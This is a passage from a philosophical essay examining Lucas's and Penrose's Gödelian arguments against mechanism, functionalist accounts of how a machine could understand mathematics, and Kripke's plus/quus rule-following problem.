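Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that his argument would fail if people were inconsistent machines, as they might be. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, while people are selective about what they say and withdraw something when they notice that they have contradicted themselves. He called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional breakdown of a machine that normally works. Penrose says much the same,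 and adds that he is concerned with the ideals by which mathematicians judge their work.

Some mistakes in proofs go unnoticed for years. The computer scientist McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Percy Heawood pointed out an error in it eleven years later. Penrose answers such objections by restricting his argument to "unassailable" beliefs, but McDermott asks how anyone could tell which beliefs those are. Some beliefs that feel certain are false, as Frege discovered when he read Russell's letter, and if Penrose means only the beliefs that never turn out to be wrong, nobody has a list of them.

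McDermott also denies that an inconsistent machine would have to assert everything. A program might answer "false" to "the earth is flat" and "true" to "the earth is not flat", but assert both every other sentence and its negation. Its output would be inconsistent even though the rules governing the computer's states are consistent. A more useful program could make mistakes in mathematics and correct them when it found them.

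Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself. But such a machine may never be able to tell that a belief is safe from further correction. In that case, there may be no program that can list the beliefs it will keep for good, and so no formal system of the kind Lucas wants to use against it.

Chalmers prefers not to rest his case against Penrose on human error. He thinks it would be odd if people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning was unsound. He is willing to grant that human reasoning is fundamentally sound despite its slips, but thinks Penrose's argument fails anyway.

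### Suppose I am F

Penrose has a second argument, towards the end of the first half of *Shadows of the Mind*, which does not require anyone to inspect F. The journal *Psyche* held a symposium on the book in 1995 (its contributors included John McCarthy, who discussed what awareness a program would need). In his contribution, Chalmers said that most commentators had missed this argument and that it was much the more interesting of the two. Slightly simplified, it runs:

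1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F proves exactly what I am able to prove.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, if I am F, F is sound.
3. Add to F the statement "I am F", and call the result F′. The statement is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I have now proved that *if* I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If I am F, then F can prove this as well. F′ includes the statement "I am F", so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence.
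6. No sound system can do that. So I am not F.

Since F could be any formal system, I am not equivalent to any of them. Chalmers says that, strictly, the argument shows only that I could not *know* that I was F. But that would still be a problem for a mechanist, because the pupil could not accept even a correct report from the neuroscientists.

One is tempted to ask why F could not go through the same reasoning about itself. Chalmers found a better objection with the help of Daryl McCullough, another contributor to the symposium. The contradiction comes from line 2, where I claim to know that I am sound, and it arises whether or not I am a machine. Suppose the pupil is certain that she never believes anything false, and she comes across this sentence:

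> The pupil does not believe this sentence.

If she believed the sentence, it would be false. She is certain that she never believes anything false, so she concludes that she does not believe it. This means that the sentence is true, so she comes to believe it, and her belief is then false.

Chalmers gives a formal version of this, using a sentence constructed by Gödel's method. He assumes that the reasoner knows what she believes, knows that she can draw simple inferences and is certain that she does not believe a contradiction. These assumptions lead to a contradiction, and none of them involves computation. Chalmers blames her certainty about her own consistency. One could reject a different assumption instead, but Penrose's argument seems to need all of them. Penrose blamed the contradiction he derived on the assumption that he was a formal system, but his other premises already produce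 one without it.

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro reached a similar verdict in 2003, and Stern confirms it in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* by going through the argument line by line. The argument relies on two principles: whatever I can prove is true, and once I have proved something, I can also prove that it is provable. In the early 1960s, John Myhill and Richard Montague showed that these harmless-sounding principles contradict each other if "provable" can apply to sentences that themselves contain the word "provable".

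Logicians usually avoid such paradoxes by restricting the words that cause them. For instance, they might divide provability into levels, with the first for sentences that do not mention provability, the second for sentences that mention only first-level provability, and so on. But the argument does not fit on any one level, because line 1 is about everything I can prove, and line 5 includes that supposition in something I can prove. Shapiro concluded that the usual restrictions either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

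Gödel told Hao Wang that if someone cleared up these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, shows that one disputed theory of truth almost yields such a proof. The argument uses the liar sentence L, which states that L is not true. Every formal system that includes classical logic proves "L or not L". In this theory of truth, "L or not L" cannot be true, because then either L or its negation would be true, and each leads to a contradiction. If the mind proves only truths, it cannot prove "L or not L", so it is not equivalent to any of these systems.

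This would be a strange way for Lucas to be right. The mind differs from the machine here because it *fails* to prove a law of classical logic that the machine proves. Stern also finds the proof unconvincing and thinks it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

The Knower paradox, a related puzzle about knowledge, has recently returned to the debate. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, considers a sentence K that is equivalent to "I do not know K". If I knew K, it would be true, since nobody can know a falsehood, and then I would not know it. So I do not know K, which means that K is true. But I seem to have proved K from premises I know, so I should know it, yet I have also proved that I don't. The paradox arises whether or not my mind is mechanical. Schwarz thinks that our concept of mathematical knowledge may be subtly inconsistent, like our concept of truth, and that no serious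 philosophical argument should depend on it.

That may go too far. People know that Peano arithmetic is consistent if they know anything of the kind, and they can use this knowledge to establish its Gödel sentence without paradox. The trouble begins when the system is supposed to be the reasoner, because the reasoning is then partly about the reasoner's own claims to knowledge.

### Gödel's disjunction

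Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that the mind could never solve by any proof it can conceive. These problems concern whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers. He allowed that both might be true.

Koellner sets out the argument for an idealised human mind that has unlimited time and paper and never makes a mistake. Suppose that some machine can produce exactly the statements this mind can prove. These statements are all true, so by Gödel's theorem there is a truth that the machine never produces. The mind therefore cannot prove this truth, and it cannot disprove it either, because its negation is false. Deciding whether the statement is true is then an absolutely unsolvable problem for human beings.

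Gödel thought both alternatives were "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". If the mind surpasses every machine, it is more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". The last claim seems false, since the inventors of chess did not know whether White could force a win. Popper made a similar point about the number sequence.

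Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, and in his 1972 note he cited the mind's constant development in support. But he did not claim to have proved this. He said in 1951 that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that could not fully understand its own workings, and that it would then mistake this inability for boundlessness.

Later logicians made this possibility precise. William Reinhardt worked with a theory in which the idealised mind knows every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows and is never wrong. He showed that the theory is consistent with such a mind being equivalent to a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that the mind could even know that it was equivalent to some machine. But it cannot know of any particular machine that it is that one, much as someone can know that some ticket will win the lottery without knowing which. Koellner suspects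 that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had refuted only the claim that one can know which machine one is.

It is unclear how much these arguments apply to actual people. Koellner remarks that most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and he is sceptical about the idealised mind that knows them all. Feferman quotes George Boolos, who thought it was not obvious what it would mean to say that someone's mind *is* a Turing machine. Feferman himself found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since mathematicians do not look for proofs by generating them mechanically one after another, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that opinion.

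### From "not computable" to "conscious"

Even if Penrose is right that no program could match human mathematicians, it would not follow that mathematics requires consciousness. He connects the two claims through the word "understanding", which he thinks should not be applied to something with no awareness of the matter in hand. He argues that people understand mathematics and that their understanding is not computable, and he infers that awareness involves something that is not computable.

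But Gödel's theorem concerns which statements a system can establish, and an unconscious thing might establish more than any computer. Suppose someone dug up a box that correctly indicated whether any given program would stop. The box would be an oracle, able to do what no Turing machine can, but we would have no more reason to think it conscious than we have for a pocket calculator. If understanding requires awareness by definition, then neither the box's answers nor a mathematician's would show understanding without some further reason to connect the answers with awareness.

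Consciousness does not seem to require special mathematical powers either. McDermott complains that Penrose treats insight, awareness and free will as one thing, so that whatever lacks one must lack them all, and asks what this implies about five-year-old children. Penrose could reply that children have a simpler form of the same understanding. Even if they do, Gödel's theorem provides no evidence about that simpler form, because a computer can do any arithmetic that a five-year-old can.

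Penrose also mentions that his argument applies to machines with oracles as well as to ordinary programs, which seems to count against his view. Given a machine with an oracle that we trust, we can use Gödel's method to find a truth that the machine cannot establish. So if the argument shows that the mind is not a computer, it should also show that the mind is not a computer with an oracle, or with some still more powerful device. Penrose speaks of a never-ending ability to "stand back" from whatever one was considering, and admits that it is hard to imagine how a physical theory could include it. An argument that would rule out any definite account of what the mind can do, computational or not, probably contains a mistake.

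Penrose is a platonist, and in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he described mathematical insight as contact with Plato's world of mathematical ideas. Feferman takes the reasoning to be that we could not know a formal system was sound unless we understood which objects it was about and saw that its axioms were true of them. Feferman replies that there are other grounds for trusting a system. Logicians can often show that a strong system is consistent if a weaker one is, and the weaker one might not involve the infinite sets that make platonism controversial. He reports that fairly weak systems are enough for most everyday mathematics.

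In 2012 Penrose said that he still regarded mathematical truth as absolute and external to us, but that whether others agreed did not significantly affect his argument. If someone who rejects platonism can accept the whole argument, its conclusion cannot include the claim that we have contact with a platonic world. So Penrose's argument does not support step 3 of the presence argument, that grasping an abstract object means having it present to consciousness. At most, it would show that brains differ from computers.

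### Whether a perfect simulation is possible

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose distinguishes four positions on computation and awareness, which Chalmers quotes:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B:** The brain's physical action produces awareness. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not by itself produce awareness.
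- **C:** The brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate it properly.
- **D:** No scientific account, physical or computational, can explain awareness.

Computational functionalists hold A. Searle holds B, because he thinks a computer could simulate a brain perfectly and still understand nothing. Penrose holds C. If Searle is right, no list of proved theorems could show whether a machine understood them, so even the AI proofs of 2026 would not help settle the question. Penrose's view implies that a machine's lack of understanding should eventually show in what it says. The presence argument needs only B. A defender who also adopts C must defend a claim about performance that might be false.

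Chalmers objects that the four positions mix up different questions. The first three are about what produces awareness, while D is about what could explain it. Someone could hold both C and D by believing that a physical process in the brain produces awareness, that no computer can simulate the process, and that nobody will ever explain why it feels like anything. Chalmers suspects that Penrose's own theory leaves Penrose holding both.

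Maudlin has a simple argument against the strongest form of C. Penrose can understand only questions of limited length, and he can answer only so many in his lifetime. The number of possible conversations with him is therefore finite, so a computer could in principle store a suitable reply for every point in each one. Like the machine that Block used against Turing's test, it would understand nothing, but no questioner could ever discover this. Penrose's claim was about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't matter that there are far too many conversations for anyone to build this computer.

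Penrose could retreat to the claim that a computer might copy what mathematicians say but not the physical process in their brains. Maudlin replies that Gödel's theorem would then be irrelevant. Physics has to account for how bodies move, including the fingers that type out a proof, and Penrose's argument connected mathematics to physics only through the claim that no computer could reproduce those movements. Even if mathematicians do not think by computing, a computer might still simulate their brains, just as computers simulate the planets very well although planets do not calculate their orbits.

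Penrose's proposed physics is speculative. In standard quantum theory, a system can be in a combination of several states until a measurement, when it jumps to one of them at random. Penrose thinks that the jump is a real physical event caused by gravity, and that its outcome depends on a law that no computer could simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells, and that moments of consciousness occur when many such jumps take place together. Critics doubt that delicate quantum states could survive long enough in anything as warm as a brain. In 2012 Penrose described preliminary experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group as encouraging, but accepted that the scepticism was understandable. Chalmers has a different worry, which would remain even if the physics were correct. Penrose finds it hard to see why a computation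 should produce experience, but Chalmers finds it just as hard to see why a quantum event in a microtubule should.

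## The functionalist account of mathematical understanding

The failure of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments removes one reason for thinking that no computer could understand mathematics, but it doesn't show that one could. Functionalists offer a positive account of what the pupil has that the one-line printing program lacks. Her mental states are organised so that she can do many things with the proof that there is no largest prime, while the program can only print it. On this account, any machine with the right organisation would understand the proof too.

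### How rules about shapes can preserve truth

Reasoning depends on what thoughts mean. When the pupil concludes that 30,031 is not prime because 59 divides it, she relies on the meanings of "prime" and "divides". Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains why this dependence on meaning once made a mechanical theory of thought look hopeless. It seemed that a little person in the head would have to read each thought, understand it and apply the right rule. But that little person would also have to think, so the theory would have left thinking unexplained.

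Formal systems offer a way out, because rules can respect the meanings of symbols without anyone consulting those meanings. Here are two rules for rewriting marks, in which *x* and *y* can be 0 with any number of Ss in front of it:

- Replace *x* + 0 with *x*.
- Replace *x* + S*y* with S(*x* + *y*).

Start with a line that is the same on both sides, and apply the rules to the right-hand side only:

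```
SS0 + SS0 = SS0 + SS0
SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0)
SS0 + SS0 = SS(SS0 + 0)
SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0
```

Each step from one line to the next only requires checking whether the mark after the second plus sign is an S or a 0. If 0 stands for zero and S for "the number after", the last line means that 2 + 2 = 4, and every line above it is also true. The second rule works because adding the number after *y* always gives one more than adding *y*, just as 2 + 2 is one more than 2 + 1. Rules like these are *truth-preserving*, meaning they never lead from true lines to a false one.

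A machine can't respond directly to what a mark means, but it can respond to the difference between S and 0 if they are different voltages. An engineer can therefore build a device that carries out this derivation and others like it, and everything it prints will be true. This is the reasoning behind Haugeland's formula about taking care of the syntax. Gödel's theorem implies, however, that no such device can print every truth of arithmetic.

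Jerry Fodor applied the idea to his inner language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, the meaning of a sentence in this language depends on the meanings of its parts. One thought can cause another because of its syntax, and if the syntax mirrors the meaning, the second thought will tend to follow logically from the first.

This also suggests how a timeless thought of the kind Frege described could affect someone. On a common view, believing something is a relation between a person and an abstract proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* illustrates this view with John's belief that Paris is north of London. Fodor explained the relation through a mental representation. On his account, the pupil believes that 97 is prime because she has an inner sentence that means that 97 is prime and functions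 as a belief. The proposition itself need not cause anything, and the explanation does not require her to be conscious of it.

In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), Bogdan doubts that cognition in general works as Fodor describes, and Haugeland calls mathematics and logic a narrow sample of intelligence. But mathematics and logic are our concern here, and Fodor's account fits them better than it fits, say, casual conversation. A bigger gap in the account is that truth-preserving rules don't explain why the inner sentence is about 97. In the derivation above, a person chose the meanings.

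### What makes a state about a number

Numbers don't cause beliefs the way zebras do, so a belief must be about 97 for some other reason. Robert Cummins argues in *Interpretational Semantics* that neither resemblance nor regular correlation with things in the world explains how mental states represent anything. Functionalists look instead at what a mental state does.

According to *conceptual-role semantics*, the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes this as extending the idea that a word's meaning is its use to include the use of symbols inside a brain or a computer. The role includes what the symbol would have done in other circumstances. For example, a symbol for 97 comes between the symbols for 96 and 98 in counting, yields 100 when one adds 3, and allows an inference from "97 is prime" to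 "7 does not divide 97". Gilbert Harman, in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as in adding up a column of figures, from using them to tell someone the result. He also insists that the role is partly external and includes activities such as counting real chairs.

On this view, grasping the number 97 means having a state with that role. A functionalist can accept steps 1 and 2 of the presence argument but denies step 3, the claim that grasping an abstract object means having it present to consciousness.

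Haugeland has an example that shows how much a role can reveal. Suppose we find a machine that prints ordinary digits and arithmetical signs in what looks like a random order. Perhaps they are in code. With fifteen different marks, there are over a trillion ways to swap their usual meanings around. Here are three of the machine's outputs, read with two different keys:

| Output | First key | Second key |
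|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

Both keys turn the outputs into equations, but only the second makes the equations true and lets us predict what the machine will do. If it prints 7 4 0 1, we can read this as "9 − 6 =" and expect the mark for three, which is ×. Haugeland concludes that the second key captures a real connection between the marks and the numbers. He seems right that the key is more than a convenient label, since we couldn't predict anything with the first key, however much we wanted to. It is less clear whether a role could ever narrow the possible keys to one.

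### Rapaport on getting used to a system

William Rapaport holds that semantics is nothing more than syntax, a view Searle thought nobody would state outright. In the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), he defines syntax as the properties of the marks in a system and their relations to one another. Semantics relates two systems, such as a language and the things it describes. But if we treat the two systems as parts of a larger one, the relations between them are relations within a single system, and so are syntax by his definition.

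This is also his answer to Searle. Some of a person's neurons fire for the word "hamburger" and others for the sight of one, all in the same network. The same could be true of a computer with a camera. A symbol's meaning is its place in the whole network. A critic will say that such a network contains only a stand-in for the hamburger, but for numerals, brains and machines are in the same position, as they were with the robot's camera.

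We often understand one system by translating it into another, but this works only if we already understand the second. Rapaport thinks the process must end with a system we have simply got used to. He cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "in mathematics you don't understand things. You just get used to them."

As an example, he presents a page of unexplained rules for marks such as F<sub>3</sub>(A, B). One rule lets the reader derive B from F<sub>3</sub>(A, B) and A. He then reveals that F<sub>3</sub> means "if … then", so this is the familiar rule for inferring B from "if A then B" and A, and the whole system is elementary logic. He believes that a reader who had practised with the marks for long enough would have come to understand them without being told.

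Most readers must feel relief at the explanation, which seems to count against Rapaport because it suggests that handling the marks had not yet given them understanding. But they had presumably learned to use "if" through practice, without translating it into anything more basic. Rapaport admits that his fundamental intuitions clash with Searle's. On his account, grasping a number is being familiar with a system where its symbol has the right place. He can accept step 4, that formal features determine what a computer does, and still deny step 3, since being familiar with a system need not involve having an object present to consciousness.

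### Dennett on predicting what a system will do

According to Daniel Dennett, we predict what people will do by assuming that they are rational, working out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and expecting them to act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system we can predict reliably and in detail in this way has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them. We can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would soon lose it a rook, although most of us don't know how its circuits work.

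This doesn't make everything a believer. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there adds nothing, because we already knew it would stay put.

Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body without thinking of the broker as having a mind. He says they would miss a real pattern, because countless different movements would count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Similarly, if the pupil is asked which number times 509 makes 30,031, writing "59", saying it and pointing to it on a chart all give the same answer. A complete physical description of a machine would therefore not show that it lacked beliefs about numbers, any more than the Martians' description shows that people lack beliefs. Dennett denies step 3, because on his view a system grasps a theorem if the most predictive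 account of its behaviour includes beliefs about that theorem. He would also say that the physical facts in step 4 do not settle whether the machine understands.

He concedes that we can attribute only minimal beliefs to simple devices. A thermostat may seem to believe that the room is cold, but the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, fewer and fewer such substitutions would work, though in principle more than one would always be possible.

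A device might need fewer connections with the world to have states about numbers than to have states about a particular boiler, because the number it registers can stay the same when its surroundings change. If someone moves a mechanical counter from a turnstile to a bottling line, for example, it starts counting bottles instead of people, but 47 clicks still make a count of 47.

Dennett's critics suspect that this makes belief a useful fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a later passage in which he sketches a view that, "strictly speaking", there are no beliefs, although we can't do without talking about them. But in the 1981 paper he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, because whether the strategy works is a matter of fact. A defender of machine understanding needs this earlier position, because if there are strictly no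 beliefs, the machine is equal to the pupil only in that neither understands anything.

### What someone who understands a theorem can do

These accounts say what makes a state about a number, but a person can think about numbers and understand very little. Functionalists usually explain the difference by what the person can do. Consider this theorem: if two whole numbers have no common factor except 1, and each of them divides *n*, then their product divides *n*. For example, 4 and 9 both divide 180, so 36 does too. Anybody can learn to recite this. Someone who understands it should also be able to do most of the following:

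- **Restate it.** A number that 36 does not divide can't be a multiple of both 4 and 9.
- **Apply it to new cases.** To find out whether 45 divides 4,140, it is enough to check 5 and 9.
- **Spot a false variant.** It sounds just as plausible that if three numbers have no factor common to all three, and each divides *n*, their product divides *n*. But 6, 10 and 15 all divide 30, and their product is 900.
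- **Explain why each hypothesis is needed.** Without the condition about common factors, 4 and 6 would be a counterexample, because both divide 12 but 24 does not. They share a factor of 2, and multiplying them counts it twice. The condition that both numbers divide *n* is needed for a duller reason, which is that whatever 36 divides, 4 and 9 divide too.

These abilities are connected. Someone who sees that the danger is counting a shared factor twice can explain the hypothesis, find the flaw in the three-number version and handle other variants they have never seen. Block's imaginary machine, which stores a separate reply to each question, would pass the same tests without any such connections.

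The account also fits how people judge someone who feels that she understands a theorem but gets it wrong. Suppose a student leaves a lecture feeling that the theorem is obvious, and that evening accepts the false version about three numbers. Her teacher will say that she hadn't understood the theorem, and once she sees the counterexample she will probably agree. The example shows that seeming to see why a theorem is true is not enough for understanding it, and that we check such experiences against what a person can do. It doesn't show that understanding is possible without experience, since the student was conscious the whole time.

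### Turing's oral examination

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing (1950) replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. With people, we avoid this problem by adopting what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". To find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", we give them an oral examination.

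Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance". The theorem about common factors would suit such an examination well. The examiner could ask whether the first condition is necessary, then suggest the version with three numbers and see whether the machine pointed out the problem.

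Turing thought it natural to say that when a machine is trying to solve *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is its subject matter. He also distinguished *errors of functioning*, such as those caused by electrical faults, from *errors of conclusion*, which can occur only if the machine's output means something. For instance, a machine that guesses general rules from examples might work exactly as designed and still print something false. To call this a mistake, we would have to treat the output as a claim about numbers.

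Pivčević (2010), in *Turing Machine as an Idea of an Intelligence Without Consciousness*, objects that an examination tests performance, while understanding requires insight, and insight requires consciousness. He borrows an example from Plato's *Meno*, in which a man who merely has the right opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there, just as a man who knows the road will.

The example may help Turing more than Pivčević. If a bridge on the road has collapsed, the man who merely has the right opinion is stuck, while a man who knows the country can suggest a way round. An examiner could tell them apart by asking about the bridge. Pivčević also writes that if a machine could converse successfully and at length in ordinary language, we should conclude that it was conscious. He therefore accepts performance as evidence of both consciousness and understanding, and disagrees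 with Turing mainly about whether consciousness still matters.

### McCarthy on programs that observe their own reasoning

Jefferson wanted a machine to know what it had written, and Penrose claimed that researchers in artificial intelligence had no idea how to give a program awareness. The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied with a sketch of how to do it. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) describes a robot whose beliefs are sentences in a logical language. A sentence has to enter one part of the robot's memory, its "consciousness", before the robot can reason with it. Conclusions go back into this part, and older sentences move to the main memory.

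Some of the sentences describe the robot's surroundings, and others describe the robot itself. The robot keeps a journal of what it has believed and done, and can observe its goals and how it arrived at its beliefs. It should be able to answer "Why don't I believe P?" If P is the false theorem about three numbers, the robot could find the journal entry where it tried 6, 10 and 15. It can also treat its whole state of mind up to now as an object to think about.

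McCarthy noticed that Gödel's second theorem makes it difficult for a robot to prove something apparently simple, such as that it can't work out someone's telephone number from what it knows. Everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, so a proof that the number doesn't follow would also prove that the robot's beliefs are consistent. But the theorem implies that the robot can't prove this from its own beliefs. McCarthy proposed that the robot conclude only that *if* its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them. Lucas's critics said people have to settle for the same kind of conditional reasoning.

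McCarthy also thought that Penrose had implicitly denied machines two kinds of reasoning that Penrose used himself. The first was reasoning about formal theories in general, which a program can also do, since theories are objects like any other. The second was drawing conclusions that new evidence might overturn, such as accepting the simplest explanation of something. McCarthy said mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections, in this informal way. A program could do the same if its rules allowed it to withdraw conclusions.

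This answers Penrose's claim that nobody had any idea where to start. It doesn't show that the robot would experience anything, because calling part of its memory "consciousness" doesn't establish whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. If a defender of the presence argument accepts this kind of self-observation as consciousness, step 4 is false, because the self-observation consists entirely of operations on symbols. If the defender doesn't accept it, step 3 must mean that grasping a number requires experience as well as the ability to think about one's own thoughts.

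Computational functionalists deny step 4 even when "consciousness" means experience. But as Campero and colleagues point out, someone could believe that computation produces experience and that no digital computer will ever have any, perhaps because the computation has to be analogue. Denying step 3 is therefore the more direct way to defend machine understanding, because it requires no theory of experience.

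### Abilities without experience

One objection is that a machine without experience could do everything on the list above and still not understand. Haugeland calls this sort of objection the "hollow shell" strategy, because people who use it accept that the machine behaves perfectly but claim that something inside is missing. He answers that nobody has much idea what consciousness is, so nobody can be sure that understanding requires it or that machines will never have it. This uncertainty is a reason for caution among confident functionalists as well as their critics.

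Each side has something to explain, so the dispute isn't only about the word "understanding", even though the two sides could agree about everything the machine does. A functionalist has to account for the pupil's impression that something happened when she saw why the remainder has to be one, and that this event *was* her coming to understand. Perhaps she was feeling what it is like to acquire a group of connected abilities all at once. A defender of step 3 has to say what experience would add to the mathematics of a machine that can already prove theorems, refute false claims and explain the difference. The natural answer is that the machine's thoughts need experience to be about numbers, because organisation alone gives it only a pattern of symbols.

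### Whether structure is enough

The derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 gives this answer some support. If S means "the next even number", SS0 is four and SSSS0 is eight, so the last line means that 4 + 4 = 8. Both rules still preserve truth. We can include multiplication too if we read its sign as "half the product of". The role of the symbols in calculation seems to fix a structure without fixing which objects are in it.

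Benacerraf raised a similar problem in 1965, about people rather than machines. Mathematicians can define the numbers as sets in more than one way. On one definition, 2 is the set that contains 0 and 1, and on another it is the set that contains only 1. Both definitions give the same ordinary arithmetic, but 0 is a member of 2 only on the first. The way people use numbers doesn't determine which definition is right, and it seems pointless to keep looking for an answer.

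*Structuralists* conclude that mathematics is about structures, and that being the number 2 is just having a certain place in one. Haugeland's comparison of two games shows why this view is attractive. In peg solitaire, the player jumps pegs over one another on a board with 33 holes, trying to finish with a single peg in the centre. Another game uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each with a letter and a numeral, and the player moves certain sets of three from basket to basket. The games look nothing alike, but every position and move in one corresponds to a position and move in the other, so anyone who solves one has solved both. Nobody would ask whether the puzzle is really about pegs or dominoes. If arithmetic is like this, a role that determines only the structure still determines everything that arithmetic is about.

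Some philosophers think this leaves out what numbers are for. Frege held that an account of the whole numbers should build in their use in answering "how many?". Snyder, Samuels and Shapiro (2019), in *Hale's argument from transitive counting*, examine a recent argument for that requirement. If sound, the argument would count against relying on the usual axioms alone. Functionalists can accept either view. If counting is part of the concept, they can include it in the role. This would help to exclude the even numbers, because somebody who counts three chairs and says "SSS0" does not mean there are six. A machine that proved theorems but couldn't count chairs would then lack part of the concept, but the missing part would be another ability rather than an experience.

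Structuralism can also help explain how a physical thing could be related to numbers. Many structuralists are platonists who regard structures as abstract, so they can accept step 1. But a physical system can have a structure without the structure acting on it, just as a row of ten strokes can have the structure of the numbers from 1 to 10. This reply is incomplete, because the sequence of numbers is infinite and any brain or machine is finite.

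### Simulating and doing

A final objection is that a computer organised like a mathematician would only simulate understanding. But simulating a calculation, unlike simulating a storm, produces a real one, and the same is true of proofs. If a program imitates a mathematician well enough to write a correct proof of a new theorem, the theorem has been proved.

Haugeland argues more generally that a single physical object can be several machines at once. When one computer imitates another, it goes through corresponding steps and makes corresponding choices, and the imitated machine is as real as the one made of wires. Most programmers write for such imitated machines and never deal with the hardware directly. So the fact that a computer handles only 0s and 1s at the lowest level does not show that it does nothing else.

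This reply works for calculating, proving and playing chess because only the form of the steps and the result matter in each case. It doesn't work for making milk, to which Searle compared thinking. To extend the reply to understanding, a functionalist has to assume that understanding is more like calculation than like making milk. The comparison with calculation therefore removes an objection to functionalism but can't establish that functionalism is true.

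## Whether a physical process can determine which function is meant

Functionalists say a mental state is about addition because of the part it plays in calculating and counting. But any person or machine does only finitely many sums, and infinitely many other functions agree with addition on all of them. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition rather than one of these other functions.

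### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is a function he calls *quus*. If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* equals *x* plus *y*. Otherwise it is 5. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125.

Suppose a child who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild, but her past answers fit both functions. If she meant addition, some fact about her should make that so. The same problem arises for an adult who has added larger numbers, because the sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any the adult has added.

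The child might say that she was following a method. She adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1, and the method works for numbers she has never seen. But the sceptic can reinterpret the method in the same way. Perhaps "carry" has always meant "carry if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise write 5 and stop". If she explains what she means by "carry", the sceptic can reinterpret the explanation too.

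The sceptic lets her use every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and still claims that none of them singles out addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic is not accusing her of forgetting anything.

### Dispositions and breakdowns

If a person was disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" even before anyone asked, this rules out Kripke's original quus, which gives 5. However, some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sums. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all her dispositions.

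Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there. In the same way, the child might be disposed to give the right sum for numbers too large for her to reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same on Alpha Centauri, whereas the child might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she could be world champion with the brain she has.

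People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who never carries when adding, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function her answers fit, 28 is the right answer. Henry Jackman suggests considering all of a person's dispositions together. Someone who never carries might still put out 19 chairs and then 19 more, count 38, and agree that her written answer was wrong. This seems a good way to identify mistakes, but it doesn't help with numbers too large for anyone to reach. Kripke also argues that what she means determines how she *should* answer, while a disposition is only a fact about how she would. Other philosophers deny that meaning imposes obligations of this kind.

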